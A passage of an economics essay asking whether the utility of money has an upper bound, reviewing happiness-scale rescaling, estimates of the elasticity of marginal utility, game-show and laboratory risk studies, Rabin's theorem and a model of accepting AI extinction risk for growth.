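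None of this is strong evidence for an unbounded function either. The highest income people named was one they would call very good, so their answers don't show how they would value a fortune. Van Praag also conceded that the numbers attached to the labels are arbitrary and that other sets would work. According to *The individual welfare function of income* (1978), random data did as well on the school's test of its curve as the answers of 12,000 consumers.

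The economist Jan Tinbergen preferred the logarithm. In *On the measurement of welfare* (1991), he attributed the Leyden group's choice to convenience and called the need for an upper limit debatable. He did mention one reported ceiling, from the French economist Maurice Allais, whose measurements followed a logarithm over most of the range but levelled off at the upper extreme.

### The Easterlin paradox

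If people divide the range of possible lives into equal steps, as the Leyden school thought, then every step comes to stand for a better life whenever that range improves. This may help explain the Easterlin paradox: average reported satisfaction hardly rises as economies grow, although richer people and richer countries report more of it at any one time. (Bond and Lang doubt that the data establish even this much. They found that whether the paradox exists depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution.)

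*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) sets out two readings. Let c be people's circumstances, a their aspirations, h their happiness and f the reporting function.

Adaptation: answer = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: answer = f(h(c), a)

Under adaptation, a family that moves to a bigger house soon wants an even bigger one and feels no better than before. Under rescaling, the family does feel better but still answers 7, because it now imagines a better life when it thinks of a 10. Adaptation would limit how much economic growth can raise a society's happiness, although a person whose income kept rising faster than their aspirations could still become happier. If people rescale instead, their happiness could rise without limit while their answers stay flat.

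Prati and Senik worked out what American happiness would look like if rescaling fully explained why people's ratings of the past differed from ratings given at the time. They used 19 US surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to place their lives, now and five years earlier, on the ladder that Kahneman and Deaton used, where 10 is the best possible life. The average was 6.58 in 1959. In 1964 it was 6.81, but people remembered being at 5.92 five years earlier.

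Some of that gap could be a memory error. To estimate it, Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, on the assumption that nobody's scale changes much in a fortnight. People remembered their earlier position as 0.12 lower than they had reported at the time. After this correction, a 6.04 on the 1964 scale stands for the same happiness as a 6.58 on the 1959 scale. If the bottom of the scale stayed fixed while the top stretched, the 1964 average on the 1959 scale was

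6.81 × 6.58/6.04 ≈ 7.4.

Prati and Senik chained nine such steps together and got an average of 17.2 for the final years of the series, on a scale that ended at 10 in 1959. If the whole scale instead moved upwards without stretching, happiness roughly doubled. GDP per person nearly tripled over the same period. If 17.2 were right, the top score in 1959 would mark only the best life that Americans then thought possible, and the average American would have gone well beyond it by the end of the series.

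However, adaptation can produce the same memories. The economist Richard Easterlin's explanation was that people recall what they had, not how they felt, and judge it by what they want now. A family that was content in a small house will then remember being dissatisfied there. Prati and Senik accept that the two readings are "observationally equivalent" and that no study has definitively separated them. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between American happiness staying flat and more than doubling.

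Some evidence suggests that rescaling is real. Among the Americans surveyed twice, 42 per cent said that their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, and 20 per cent said that it had fallen. In Ukraine, average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. With Prati and Senik's correction, it fell by about two steps, which is more plausible than no change. In a British panel, changes in the corrected scores were also closer than changes in the raw scores to people's own sense of whether their lives had improved. This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because both the corrected scores and the sense of improvement rely on people looking back from the present.

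The size of the American result depends heavily on how much of the change in each five-year step is attributed to rescaling rather than adaptation. The top of the scale stretches by about 10 per cent in each step, which compounds to a factor of 2.4 over nine steps. If half of each step were adaptation, the factor would be only about 1.6, and the final average would be about 11 on the 1959 scale. That average would stay below 10 if rescaling accounted for less than about two fifths of each step.

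## How fast does extra money lose value, and does that imply a ceiling?

Happiness scales are not a good way to compare the gain from one rise in income with the gain from the next, so economists have also tried to compare these gains using behaviour. They try to estimate the elasticity of marginal utility, η, which is the percentage fall in the value of an extra dollar when income or consumption rises by one per cent.

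### The threshold at one

Most estimates assume isoelastic utility, in which η is the same for rich and poor. If c is a person's consumption as a multiple of its present level, then

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η), or ln c if η = 1.

Present consumption has a utility of 0. When η is above 1, c^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches a ceiling of 1/(η−1). At η = 2 the ceiling is 1, and a person gets halfway there by doubling their consumption and nine tenths of the way by multiplying it by ten. When η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling. (Cramer's square root has an η of 0.5 and Bernoulli's logarithm has an η of 1.)

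If η is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so it has no floor. However large the prize and however small the chance of losing, a person would then refuse a gamble if losing left them with little enough to consume. If η is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling, so no constant η gives both a floor and a ceiling.

For utility to have both an upper and a lower bound, relative risk aversion (the dislike of risks measured as shares of wealth) has to rise from below 1 among the very poor to above 1 among the very rich. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* connects this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1965 hypothesis that relative risk aversion increases with wealth. The general formula for relative risk aversion is −c·u″(c)/u′(c), which equals η if the same utility function describes both risk and welfare.

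Arrow also stated the general condition for a ceiling, and Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, gives a formal derivation. (CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, another name for isoelastic utility.) Suppose that above some consumption level x, relative risk aversion never drops below a number b that is greater than 1. Marginal utility then falls at least as fast as c^(−b), and adding up all the gains still to come gives

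ceiling − u(x) ≤ x·u′(x)/(b − 1).

If relative risk aversion instead stays at or below 1, marginal utility falls no faster than 1/c and the gains pile up without limit. The borderline case, where it stays above 1 but gets ever closer to it, can go either way. The function ln(ln c) has a relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/ln c and no ceiling, while −1/ln c has 1 + 2/ln c and a ceiling of zero. (Suen's own statement, that staying above 1 is enough, therefore needs the safety margin b.)

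An η of 1.5 measured among ordinary households implies a ceiling only if η stays above 1 for wealth higher than any in the data.

### Six ways to estimate η

The most common method estimates η from how people spread their spending over time. When interest rates rise, saving earns more, and people with a low η postpone more of their spending. If an extra percentage point of interest raises the yearly growth of consumption by half a point, η is 1/0.5 = 2. This method assumes that people plan rationally, can save and borrow freely, and enjoy each year's spending independently of what they spent in other years. The estimates are also unstable, because η is the inverse of a slope that is often close to zero. Of these estimates for the United States and Britain, 14 per cent are negative and 26 per cent are above 5.

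A second method uses demand for a broad category of goods, usually food. Let y be the percentage rise in food purchases when income rises by one per cent, p the percentage fall when food prices rise by one per cent (with compensation for the lost purchasing power), and w the share of the budget that goes on food. The economist Ragnar Frisch showed in 1959 that

η = y(1 − wy)/p.

With y = 0.5, p = 0.35 and w = 0.15, η is about 1.3. The formula holds only if how much a person enjoys food does not depend on what else they have, such as a nice house to eat it in.

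Insurance gives a more direct measure of risk aversion. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, and the loading, λ, is the extra charge as a fraction of expected claims. In the standard model, people insure a share 1 − λ/η of their wealth, where η is their relative risk aversion. If they insure 80 per cent at a loading of 30 per cent, η is 1.5. The model assumes that customers know how likely they are to claim and that η is the same at every level of wealth. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (Levy, 2024) reports that George Szpiro, who developed the method in 1986, put the American figure between 1.2 and 1.8.

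Tax schedules reveal η if governments set taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. In that case

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate)/ln(1 − average tax rate),

which is 1.6 for someone with a marginal rate of 30 per cent and an average rate of 20 per cent. But governments also care about incentives and lobbyists, and at best this measures what politicians believe about the value of money.

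*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimated η from people's answers to happiness surveys rather than from their behaviour. It used six surveys from more than 50 countries. The six estimates all fell between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). At 1.26, each doubling of income adds about 16 per cent less happiness than the one before.

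These very different surveys agree impressively well, but the estimates assume that people report their happiness on an even scale. Layard and colleagues tested this assumption. In a German survey that followed the same people for years, unexplained ups and downs in reported happiness were smaller among happier people, which suggests that answers bunch up near the top of the scale. Correcting for this lowered η only to 1.24. The correction is probably small because doubling income moves people's answers by only a quarter to just over half a point out of 10, and an uneven scale is close to even over such a short range.

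A bigger problem for our question is that they left out the people whose incomes were most unusually high or low for their circumstances, 5 per cent at each extreme. They had good reason to suspect that these incomes were errors or temporary, but the exclusion removes many of the people who would tell us most about a ceiling. In Killingsworth's phone data, which include higher incomes, well-being rises in a straight line with log income, which means η is 1.

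The last method is to ask people directly. For *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) had interviewers ask 278 Americans to imagine two families like their own, one with twice the income of the other. They were asked whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to the poorer family than $4,000 would to the richer one. Someone who finds the two equal has an η of 2, because doubling income has cut the value of a dollar to a quarter. The dividing line for a ceiling is an η of 1, where $2,000 would matter as much to the richer family as $1,000 would to the poorer one. The questions are hard, so the researchers had to model people's mistakes as well as their preferences.

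### What the pooled estimates imply

A meta-analysis combined 1,711 estimates of η for the United States and Britain. Their average, weighted towards more precise studies, was 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05.

If η really were 1.61 at every level of consumption, the ceiling would be close. A tenfold rise in consumption captures 1 − 10^(1−η) of all the utility that money could ever add, which is about 75 per cent. Now suppose a person can stake half of their present consumption on a chance p of some prize. Halving consumption costs (2^(η−1) − 1)/(η−1), and the most they can gain is 1/(η−1). Putting both into the choice test from the first section shows that they refuse every prize when

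p ≤ 1 − 2^(1−η).

At η = 1.61 the right-hand side is 0.34, so the person refuses a one-in-three chance of any fortune at all.

| η | Share of all possible gain from a tenfold rise | Chance of winning at or below which they refuse any prize | Prize that makes a one-in-three chance worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, because the possible gain is infinite | no such chance | over 4 times present consumption |
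| 1.18 | 34% | 12% | over 5.6 times present consumption |
| 1.61 | 75% | 34% | no prize is enough |
| 2.05 | 91% | 52% | no prize is enough |

At the low end of the interval, where η is 1.18, utility still has a ceiling, but it is so far away that the person behaves much like someone with logarithmic utility when the prize is a few times their present consumption. Their choices differ at longer odds, such as a 10 per cent chance of winning, where the person with an η of 1.18 refuses the gamble however large the prize, while the person with logarithmic utility accepts it for a prize of just over 512 times their present consumption.

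I would not rely heavily on this interval to determine whether η is above or below 1, even though it excludes 1 and so appears to support a ceiling.

Most of the estimates come from the fragile saving method, which averaged 1.7, while studies of consumer demand averaged 1.2. Older studies averaged 1.9 and newer ones 1.1. None of these differences was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the others, but a tenfold rise in consumption gives 87 per cent of the possible gain in utility at 1.9 and only 21 per cent at 1.1. The interval is for the average across studies, not the spread across people, so many people could be below 1 even if the average is above it.

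*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) collected 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. The raw estimates averaged 7.5 in economics journals and 45 in finance journals. These averages are far too high because researchers tend to distrust and discard negative or insignificant estimates, but have no obvious upper limit above which to discard large ones.

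To correct for this, Elminejad and colleagues examined how the estimates change with their standard errors. Imprecise studies reported much higher risk aversion than precise ones, and the trend line shows what a perfectly precise study would find. After this and several more flexible corrections, their summary figures were about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. (The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), gives the same figures.)

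An estimate of "about 1" doesn't settle whether there is a ceiling, because 1 is the threshold. The individual corrections for economics give values on both sides of it, from 0.37 to 1.17. The finance figures mostly imply a ceiling, but they range from 0.6 to 11 depending on the method, and they come largely from asset prices, which reflect the choices of investors rather than of people in general.

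It is also unclear how relative risk aversion changes as people get richer. Studies of stockholders and wealthy households tend to find lower values, the opposite of what Arrow expected, but this may only mean that people who don't mind risk buy more shares.

### Do these numbers measure one thing?

These methods don't seem to estimate the same η, as they would if a single isoelastic function governed saving, gambling, giving and feeling. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek, which Elminejad and colleagues cite, found that consumption growth rises by about a third of a percentage point for each extra percentage point of interest, after correction for publication bias. That implies an η of about 3 for spending over time, compared with about 1 for risk in the economics studies. Elminejad and colleagues therefore warn against reading their estimate of 1 as support for logarithmic utility.

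Kimball and colleagues found the same disagreement within one group of people. The median curvature ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the type of question. It was highest for questions about how much parents would give their adult children, followed by risky jobs, comparisons between rich and poor families, and the timing of purchases. People were not answering at random, because their answers to two versions of the same type of question were highly correlated (0.84 for inequality and 0.87 for risk). But the correlation between inequality and risk was only about 0.3, and attitudes to timing were almost unrelated to anything else. These results are hard to reconcile with a single η, although the sample was small, especially for the questions about giving, which only 97 people answered in the first round.

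The largest mismatch is with laboratory gambles. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average curvature of 0.33 for gains, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.31 to 0.36. If this were η, utility would have no ceiling, because a prize ten times as large would always have 4.7 times the utility.

But these studies use prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to what they have now, not their total wealth. At a curvature of 0.33, the hundredth dollar of a prize is worth 78 per cent less than the first. For someone with $50,000 and an η of 1.61 over total wealth, the hundredth dollar is worth only 0.3 per cent less. Extra money loses value much faster on the laboratory curve than on the wealth curve over small prizes, and much more slowly over fortunes, so neither curve can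 be used in place of the other. Imai and colleagues also found that the curvature depended on how experimenters asked the question, which is a reason to doubt extrapolations to millions.

The risk estimates are most relevant to whether the utility that guides gambles has a ceiling, and the happiness estimates are most relevant to whether felt wellbeing has one. The 1.61 average combines both with other kinds of estimates.

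### Must relative risk aversion be close to 1?

Levy tries to estimate people's relative risk aversion with two thought experiments. In the first, a person chooses between $10 million for certain and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of $10^15, roughly all the wealth in the world, and a 99 per cent chance of ending up with $1. Someone with a constant relative risk aversion below 0.75 takes the gamble. In the second, the choice is between $1 for certain and even odds of 1 cent or a prize. Someone with a risk aversion above 1.15 takes the dollar even if the prize is all the wealth in the world. Levy thinks very few people would do either, and concludes that relative risk aversion must lie between 0.75 and 1.15.

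This range includes 1, so even if Levy is right, we cannot tell from it whether utility has a ceiling. At 1.15, utility has a ceiling, but a tenfold rise in consumption achieves only 29 per cent of the possible gain.

The upper limit is also weaker than it looks. It comes from comparing total wealth of 1 cent with total wealth of $1, so it tests how fast utility falls near zero, not whether it levels off at high wealth. To apply the result to high wealth, Levy has to assume that relative risk aversion is the same from 1 cent to $10^15, a range of seventeen powers of ten.

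Without that assumption, a person can easily pass both tests and still have a ceiling on their utility. Suppose their relative risk aversion is 0.2 below $10,000 and 2 above it. They prefer the certain $10 million in the first choice. In the second, they accept the gamble for any prize above about $2.34, which is within the range of $2 to $100 that Levy expects from most people. Yet their utility has a ceiling, and the first $10,000 gives them more than half of the utility they could get from any amount of wealth.

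Logarithmic utility, which Levy favours, makes an implausible prediction about a small variation of the first choice. It implies that a person would take a certain $1.50 over $1 with a 1 per cent chance of owning the world, because the gamble's average base-10 logarithm is 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, which makes it worth only 10^0.15, or $1.41. Hardly anyone would make that choice either. The most likely explanation is that no constant value of relative risk aversion describes people over such a range. Levy's first choice is still useful, because it makes a very low relative risk aversion at large fortunes hard to believe.

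### What depends on it

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), shows how much can depend on η. In its simplest model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. Society has to decide how long to use it.

The answer depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, u(c)/(c·u′(c)), with the utility of being dead set at zero. Jones estimates this ratio at about 6 for Americans today, valuing a year of life at $250,000 and taking annual consumption to be about $40,000. Another year of AI is worthwhile if the ratio is below the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money.

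With logarithmic utility (η = 1) it rises slowly. Society runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction. At η = 2, society stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 per cent chance. At η = 3, it accepts 2 per cent. The results also depend on the annual risk of extinction, and Jones says the figures for that risk are made up. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not run the AI at any of these three values of η.

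A second model estimates how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent change in growth. The table includes an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The rows for 1.61 (the pooled estimate) and 1.18 (its lower limit) come from putting those values into Jones's formula.

| η | Acceptable risk for 10% growth a year | Acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
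|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.18 | 21% | 41% |
| 1.61 | 8% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At η = 2, utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so infinite wealth can add only a sixth to the value of being alive. In the last column, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable if η is 1 or less.

The ceiling applies only to consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth at η = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because in this model extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do.

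Jones finds the result for η of 1 or less unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values above 1. But some evidence about how people value their own lives suggests that η is below 1. In Jones's model, a one per cent rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by η + 1/6 per cent at today's levels. Studies of what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death find that this value rises by only about 0.6 per cent when income rises by one per cent, which would put η near 0.4 and remove the ceiling. The researchers who reported the 1.61 average dismissed this kind of inference, arguing that a simple model of wealth leaves out most of what people feel about dying. They may be right, but the same objection applies to using such a model to decide how much risk of extinction to accept.

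## How do people choose when large sums are really at stake?

Many estimates of risk aversion come from small laboratory gambles or imagined choices. A ceiling on utility should be easier to see when people choose between sums that could change their lives, but few researchers can afford to offer such sums. Some have run experiments in poor countries, where a modest budget goes further, and others have studied game shows, where broadcasters pay for the prizes.

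### A month's wages on a coin toss

In *Attitudes toward Risk*, Binswanger (1980) let villagers in a poor, drought-prone part of India choose among gambles on a coin toss. The table gives the main options in rupees.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 45 | 95 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 150 | 90 |
| E | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| F | 0 | 200 | 100 |

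The villagers first played for a hundredth of these amounts, then a tenth, then the full amounts. At full stakes, the top prize was more than an unskilled labourer earned in a month. The villagers had days to think and could consult relatives.

The household heads became more cautious as the stakes rose. In the three villages where Binswanger tested every level, 34 per cent chose E or F at the lowest stakes, 21 per cent at the middle level and 9 per cent at full stakes. When he asked about stakes ten times the full level, without paying out, only one of 118 chose E or F.

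Any utility function with diminishing marginal utility, bounded or not, is nearly straight over small sums and bends more over large ones, so growing caution is not evidence of a ceiling. But the villagers were surprisingly cautious given what they owned. At full stakes, 82 per cent chose C or something safer. Someone with logarithmic utility would prefer C to E only if their total wealth was below 130 rupees, but the average household in the study owned about 22,000 rupees' worth of property. Richer villagers were hardly any bolder than poorer ones, while those who had won earlier tosses took more risk. The villagers seem to have judged each gamble largely on its own, rather than as a small change in their total wealth.

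In 1992, the economists Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata used the same approach with students at Beijing University, who were also less willing to take risks when the prizes were larger. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested American participants with prizes of up to several hundred dollars. *Who really wants to be a millionaire?* (Hartley, Lanot and Walker, 2006) reports that Holt and Laury's estimates of relative risk aversion rose from about 0.3 at low prizes to about 0.9 at high ones. People's answers about imaginary lotteries matched their real choices only when the gambles were small.

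### Deal or No Deal

Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) point out in *Deal or No Deal?* that the stakes in experiments like Binswanger's are typically no more than a month's income. They studied a television game with much larger prizes.

In the standard version, 26 closed briefcases contain 26 known sums of money. The contestant picks one, which stays closed, and then opens six of the others, removing their sums from the game. A "banker" offers to buy the contestant's briefcase. The contestant can take the money ("Deal") or refuse ("No Deal"), open five more briefcases and hear a new offer. There are up to nine offers, and by the last one only two briefcases remain. The first offer is usually below 10 per cent of the average remaining prize, and later offers rise towards 100 per cent.

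The game needs almost no skill, and everyone can see the odds. Post and colleagues recorded every decision by 151 contestants in three countries and fitted the expo-power utility function, which allows relative risk aversion to change with the size of the sums:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−α(W + x)^(1−β)))/α

Here x is the prize, W is the wealth the contestant mentally adds it to, and α and β control the curvature. If α is positive and β is below 1, the exponential term shrinks to zero as the prize grows, so utility approaches a ceiling of 1/α. As α approaches zero, the function becomes isoelastic with η = β, which has no ceiling when β is below 1.

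| | Netherlands | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 51 | 47 | 53 |
| Average prize at the start | €400,000 | €25,000 | €105,000 |
| Usual top prize | €5 million | €250,000 | €800,000 |
| α | 0.424 | 0.0000158 | 0.0000418 |
| β | 0.791 | 0 | 0.171 |
| W | €75,203 | €544 | €101,898 |
| Certain sum as good as an even chance of an unlimited fortune | €75,000 | €44,000 | €160,000 |

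All three sets of estimates imply that utility has a low ceiling. The last row follows from the formula. Someone with the Dutch utility function would rather have €80,000 for certain than a 50% chance of any fortune, however large.

Post and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they had good reason to distrust the curve at large sums. On that curve, a 50 per cent chance of winning €1 million is worth only about €70,000, which they consider implausible. Contestants with hundreds of thousands of euros at stake took more risk than the curve predicts, and many refused offers of more than 75 per cent of the average remaining prize. Contestants also differed greatly, and ten of the 51 Dutch contestants accepted the third offer, at an average of 36 per cent of an expected prize of about €410,000.

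### Frank, Susanne and the effect of luck

A Dutch contestant called Frank still had a €500,000 prize in play after six rounds. Then he opened the briefcase containing it, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. From then on he turned down good offers. In the last round he refused a certain €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Susanne, a German contestant, was very lucky and reached the last round with only €100,000 and €150,000 left. She refused €125,000, exactly the average of the two, and won €150,000.

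Many other contestants behaved like them. Post and colleagues classed contestants in each round as losers, winners or neutral, according to their luck so far. From the second round on, neutral contestants in the Dutch game accepted 31 per cent of offers, winners 25 per cent and losers 14 per cent. The German and American games showed the same pattern.

In the usual form of expected utility theory, how someone arrived at a choice should not affect what they choose. Frank's last decision should depend on €6,000, €10, €10,000 and his wealth, but not on the €500,000 he had just lost. To explain both why unlucky people are bold when playing for small sums and why others are cautious when playing for large ones, a single utility curve must be nearly straight at low amounts and bend sharply at higher ones, which gives it a low ceiling.

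Post and colleagues tested this by having students play the game in a classroom. They divided the Dutch prizes by 10,000 for one group, making the average prize about €40, and by 1,000 for another, making it about €400. Both groups stopped at round 6.9 on average, and the best offers they refused averaged 82.4 and 82.5 per cent of the expected prize. If utility depended on the amount of money, the second group should have been much more cautious. To fit these choices, the utility function had to be rescaled roughly tenfold along with the prizes. The small-stakes curve values an even chance of €1,000 at only €36, whereas the large-stakes curve gives a similarly low value, relative to the prize, only for an even chance of €10,000.

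A ceiling that rises tenfold when the prizes do is unlikely to be a limit on the value of money. Van den Assem's doctoral thesis, *Deal or No Deal?*, which has the same title as the article, found the same pattern in the television game show. Across ten editions, with more than 1,100 contestants and about 6,400 choices, people responded mainly to how their stakes compared with the prizes at the start of the game, and only weakly to the absolute sums.

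Post and colleagues did better with a version of prospect theory in which people judge prizes against a reference point that is slow to adjust to events. Frank was still thinking of €500,000, so every prize left on the board looked like a loss to him, and people tend to gamble to escape losses. This model correctly predicted 85 per cent of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76 per cent for the expo-power function. The researchers did not reject expected utility altogether, because a utility function that changed with a player's luck might also fit, but such a function would not have one fixed ceiling to measure.

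### Other shows, other estimates

In *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, a contestant answers up to 15 multiple-choice questions, and the prize roughly doubles with each correct answer. After seeing a question, the contestant can leave with the winnings so far instead of answering. After a wrong answer, they drop back to £32,000, £1,000 or nothing, depending on how far they had got.

The final question shows how such a game can distinguish between utility functions. The contestant can keep £500,000 or answer, leaving with £1 million if right and £32,000 if wrong. If their utility is the logarithm of their winnings, they should answer if they are more than 80 per cent sure. With isoelastic utility and an η of 1.61, the pooled estimate from the previous section, they would need to be 93 per cent sure. However large the prize, they would still need to be at least 81 per cent sure.

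Hartley and colleagues analysed 515 British contestants on *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, three of whom won the million. This game is harder to interpret than *Deal or No Deal* because the researchers had to estimate how sure contestants were of their answers. Their estimate of relative risk aversion was 1.018, which technically implies a ceiling on utility. But a tenfold increase in wealth would provide only 4 per cent of the possible gain in utility, and getting halfway to the ceiling would require multiplying wealth by about 5 × 10¹⁶. *Who Really Wants to Be a Millionaire?* (Hartley, Lanot and Walker, 2014), the later journal version, rejects constant relative risk aversion statistically but still finds that a logarithm fits well over a large range.

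The Italian Deal or No Deal also suggests logarithmic utility. Bombardini and Trebbi (2010), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, estimated that contestants had an average relative risk aversion of about 1, with a standard deviation of about 1, so many were probably well above or below the threshold for a ceiling. One contestant, a housekeeper with an even chance of €1 or €100,000, refused €33,000 and won €1. If she was maximising expected utility, €100,000 must have been worth at least twice as much to her as €33,000, which rules out a very low ceiling. Someone with logarithmic utility would have made the same choice if they owned more than about €32,000.

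Estimates from other shows vary widely. Bombardini and Trebbi report an estimated risk aversion of 4.8 from *Card Sharks*, where contestants bet on whether the next playing card will be higher or lower. At 4.8, doubling a person's wealth would give them 93 per cent of all the utility that more money could ever add. For *Jeopardy!*, a quiz with betting, a study could not reject a risk aversion of zero. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that the odds in *Card Sharks* are hard to calculate, which could distort the estimate. The *Jeopardy!* estimate could be too low, because overconfident people in a quiz look as if they don't mind risk.

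Contestants may also be unusual people. The American producers of *Deal or No Deal* picked lively contestants, and the Dutch show drew its audience from lottery players. Just before the Dutch main game, the two remaining candidates could leave with a prize worth at least €20,000, so the more cautious ones may have dropped out. Contestants on *Millionaire* seem more typical. Hartley and colleagues surveyed people who had been invited to the studio. Only a third replied, but after adjusting for the large majority of men, those who did were about as likely as other Britons to insure their belongings and play the lottery.

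Contestants also have just a few minutes to decide, with millions watching and relatives giving advice. The classroom games don't remove this pressure, because Post and colleagues deliberately recreated the host, the cameras and the shouting audience.

The prizes are also smaller than they seem. The average Dutch contestant won about €227,000, or nine years of the median household income of €25,000. That household would earn €1 million over a 40-year working life. The top prize was €5 million, but nobody in the sample won more than €1.5 million.

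### Rabin's theorem

A person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. This is the best-known case of a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Rabin assumed that the person maximises the expected utility of total wealth and that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

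Let r be the utility the person would lose with their last $100. Since they refuse the bet, winning $110 adds at most r. Now suppose they are $110 richer. They still refuse, so a second $110 adds no more than the $100 just below it, which is at most 10/11 of what the first $110 added. The third adds at most 10/11 of the second, and so on. All the money in the world therefore adds at most

r·(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

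Successive losses, by contrast, lower utility by growing amounts. The first and second $100 lost each lower it by at least r. Someone who has lost $200 also refuses the bet, so losing a third $100 would lower their utility at least as much as winning $110 would raise it. Winning $110 would return the second $100 and a tenth of the first, which together are worth at least 1.1r. By the same reasoning, losing the fourth $100 lowers utility by at least 1.2r, and losing $1,000 lowers it by at least 14r in total. No prize can make up for that, since no fortune adds more than 11r.

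This is a true ceiling, and it follows from reluctance to bet $100 alone. Few readers believe in it, because people who dislike small bets also buy shares, start businesses and turn down cash offers on television game shows. Holt and Laury had estimated a utility function from much smaller prizes. Post and colleagues found that game-show contestants with that function would generally have accepted the first offer, but none of the 151 contestants did. If a theory and a common habit together imply something nearly everyone rejects, either the theory or the description of the habit must be wrong. Rabin blamed the theory, and argued that people judge small bets in isolation and feel losses more keenly than gains.

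The description can also be challenged, but if we suppose that rich people accept the small bet, the argument still leads to an absurd result, even though it no longer implies a ceiling. Suppose someone with $290,000 would refuse the small bet at any wealth up to $300,000. Above that level, assume only that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. The same steps show that this person would still refuse a bet with even chances of losing $1,000 and winning $1.8 million.

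The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that Rabin's argument applies to only one version of expected utility theory. The theory says that people average utilities, but these can be utilities of the income from a gamble rather than of total wealth. A person could then refuse the $100 bet at every level of wealth because they face the same choice each time, between −$100, $0 and $110. We could learn nothing from those refusals about how they value a million dollars.

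This saves expected utility from the theorem, but it also makes gambles weaker evidence that the utility of wealth is bounded. If people evaluate each gamble from zero, a person could have bounded utility for the winnings from any one gamble and still value each addition to their fortune. Bombardini and Trebbi think the reply may be unnecessary for their contestants, who were almost indifferent to risk when the prizes were small and cautious when they were large, as someone with a single logarithmic utility function should be. But Binswanger's villagers were far too cautious over small sums to fit such a function.

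### Do richer people take bigger risks?

Investment choices avoid some of these problems, because people make them in private and may have most of their savings at stake. If relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, richer people should put the same fraction of their wealth into risky assets such as stocks as poorer people do, other things being equal. If it rises with wealth, as Arrow supposed, richer people should put in a smaller fraction.

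Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella followed Italian households over time and found that this share hardly changed as their financial wealth changed. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found much the same in the United States, but they also found that households were slow to adjust their investments, and a household that ignores its portfolio can look as if it has constant risk aversion. Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini studied Swedish twins, which helps control for upbringing and genes. They found that the share in risky assets rose with financial wealth, which suggests that relative risk aversion falls as people get richer.

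None of these results supports Arrow's hypothesis, but they don't show whether relative risk aversion is above or below 1, because constant values of 0.8 and 1.2 predict the same flat line. Estimates of relative risk aversion based on investments vary widely. Hartley and colleagues cite 1.44 for British shareholders, and about 6 for single men and 9 for single women in the United States.

### Bounds without a formula

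Most of these estimates depend on a formula for utility that researchers chose in advance. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) presents a method that needs no such formula, though it still assumes that people maximise expected utility and that each additional unit of money is worth no more to them than the one before.

They applied it to an earlier experiment with 1,182 members of a Dutch survey panel. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an even chance. The accounts had different prices. Suppose one costs twice as much per euro of payout, and a person buys €20 from it and €40 from the cheaper one. At the best division of the budget, marginal utility is proportional to price, so an extra euro must be worth twice as much to the person at €20 as at €40. Relative risk aversion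 between those two sums then averages

ln(2)/ln(40/20) = 1.

If the person had bought €30 and €40 at the same prices, their risk aversion would average ln(2)/ln(40/30), or about 2.4. With 25 choices, a computer can search for the narrowest range of risk aversion that explains them all.

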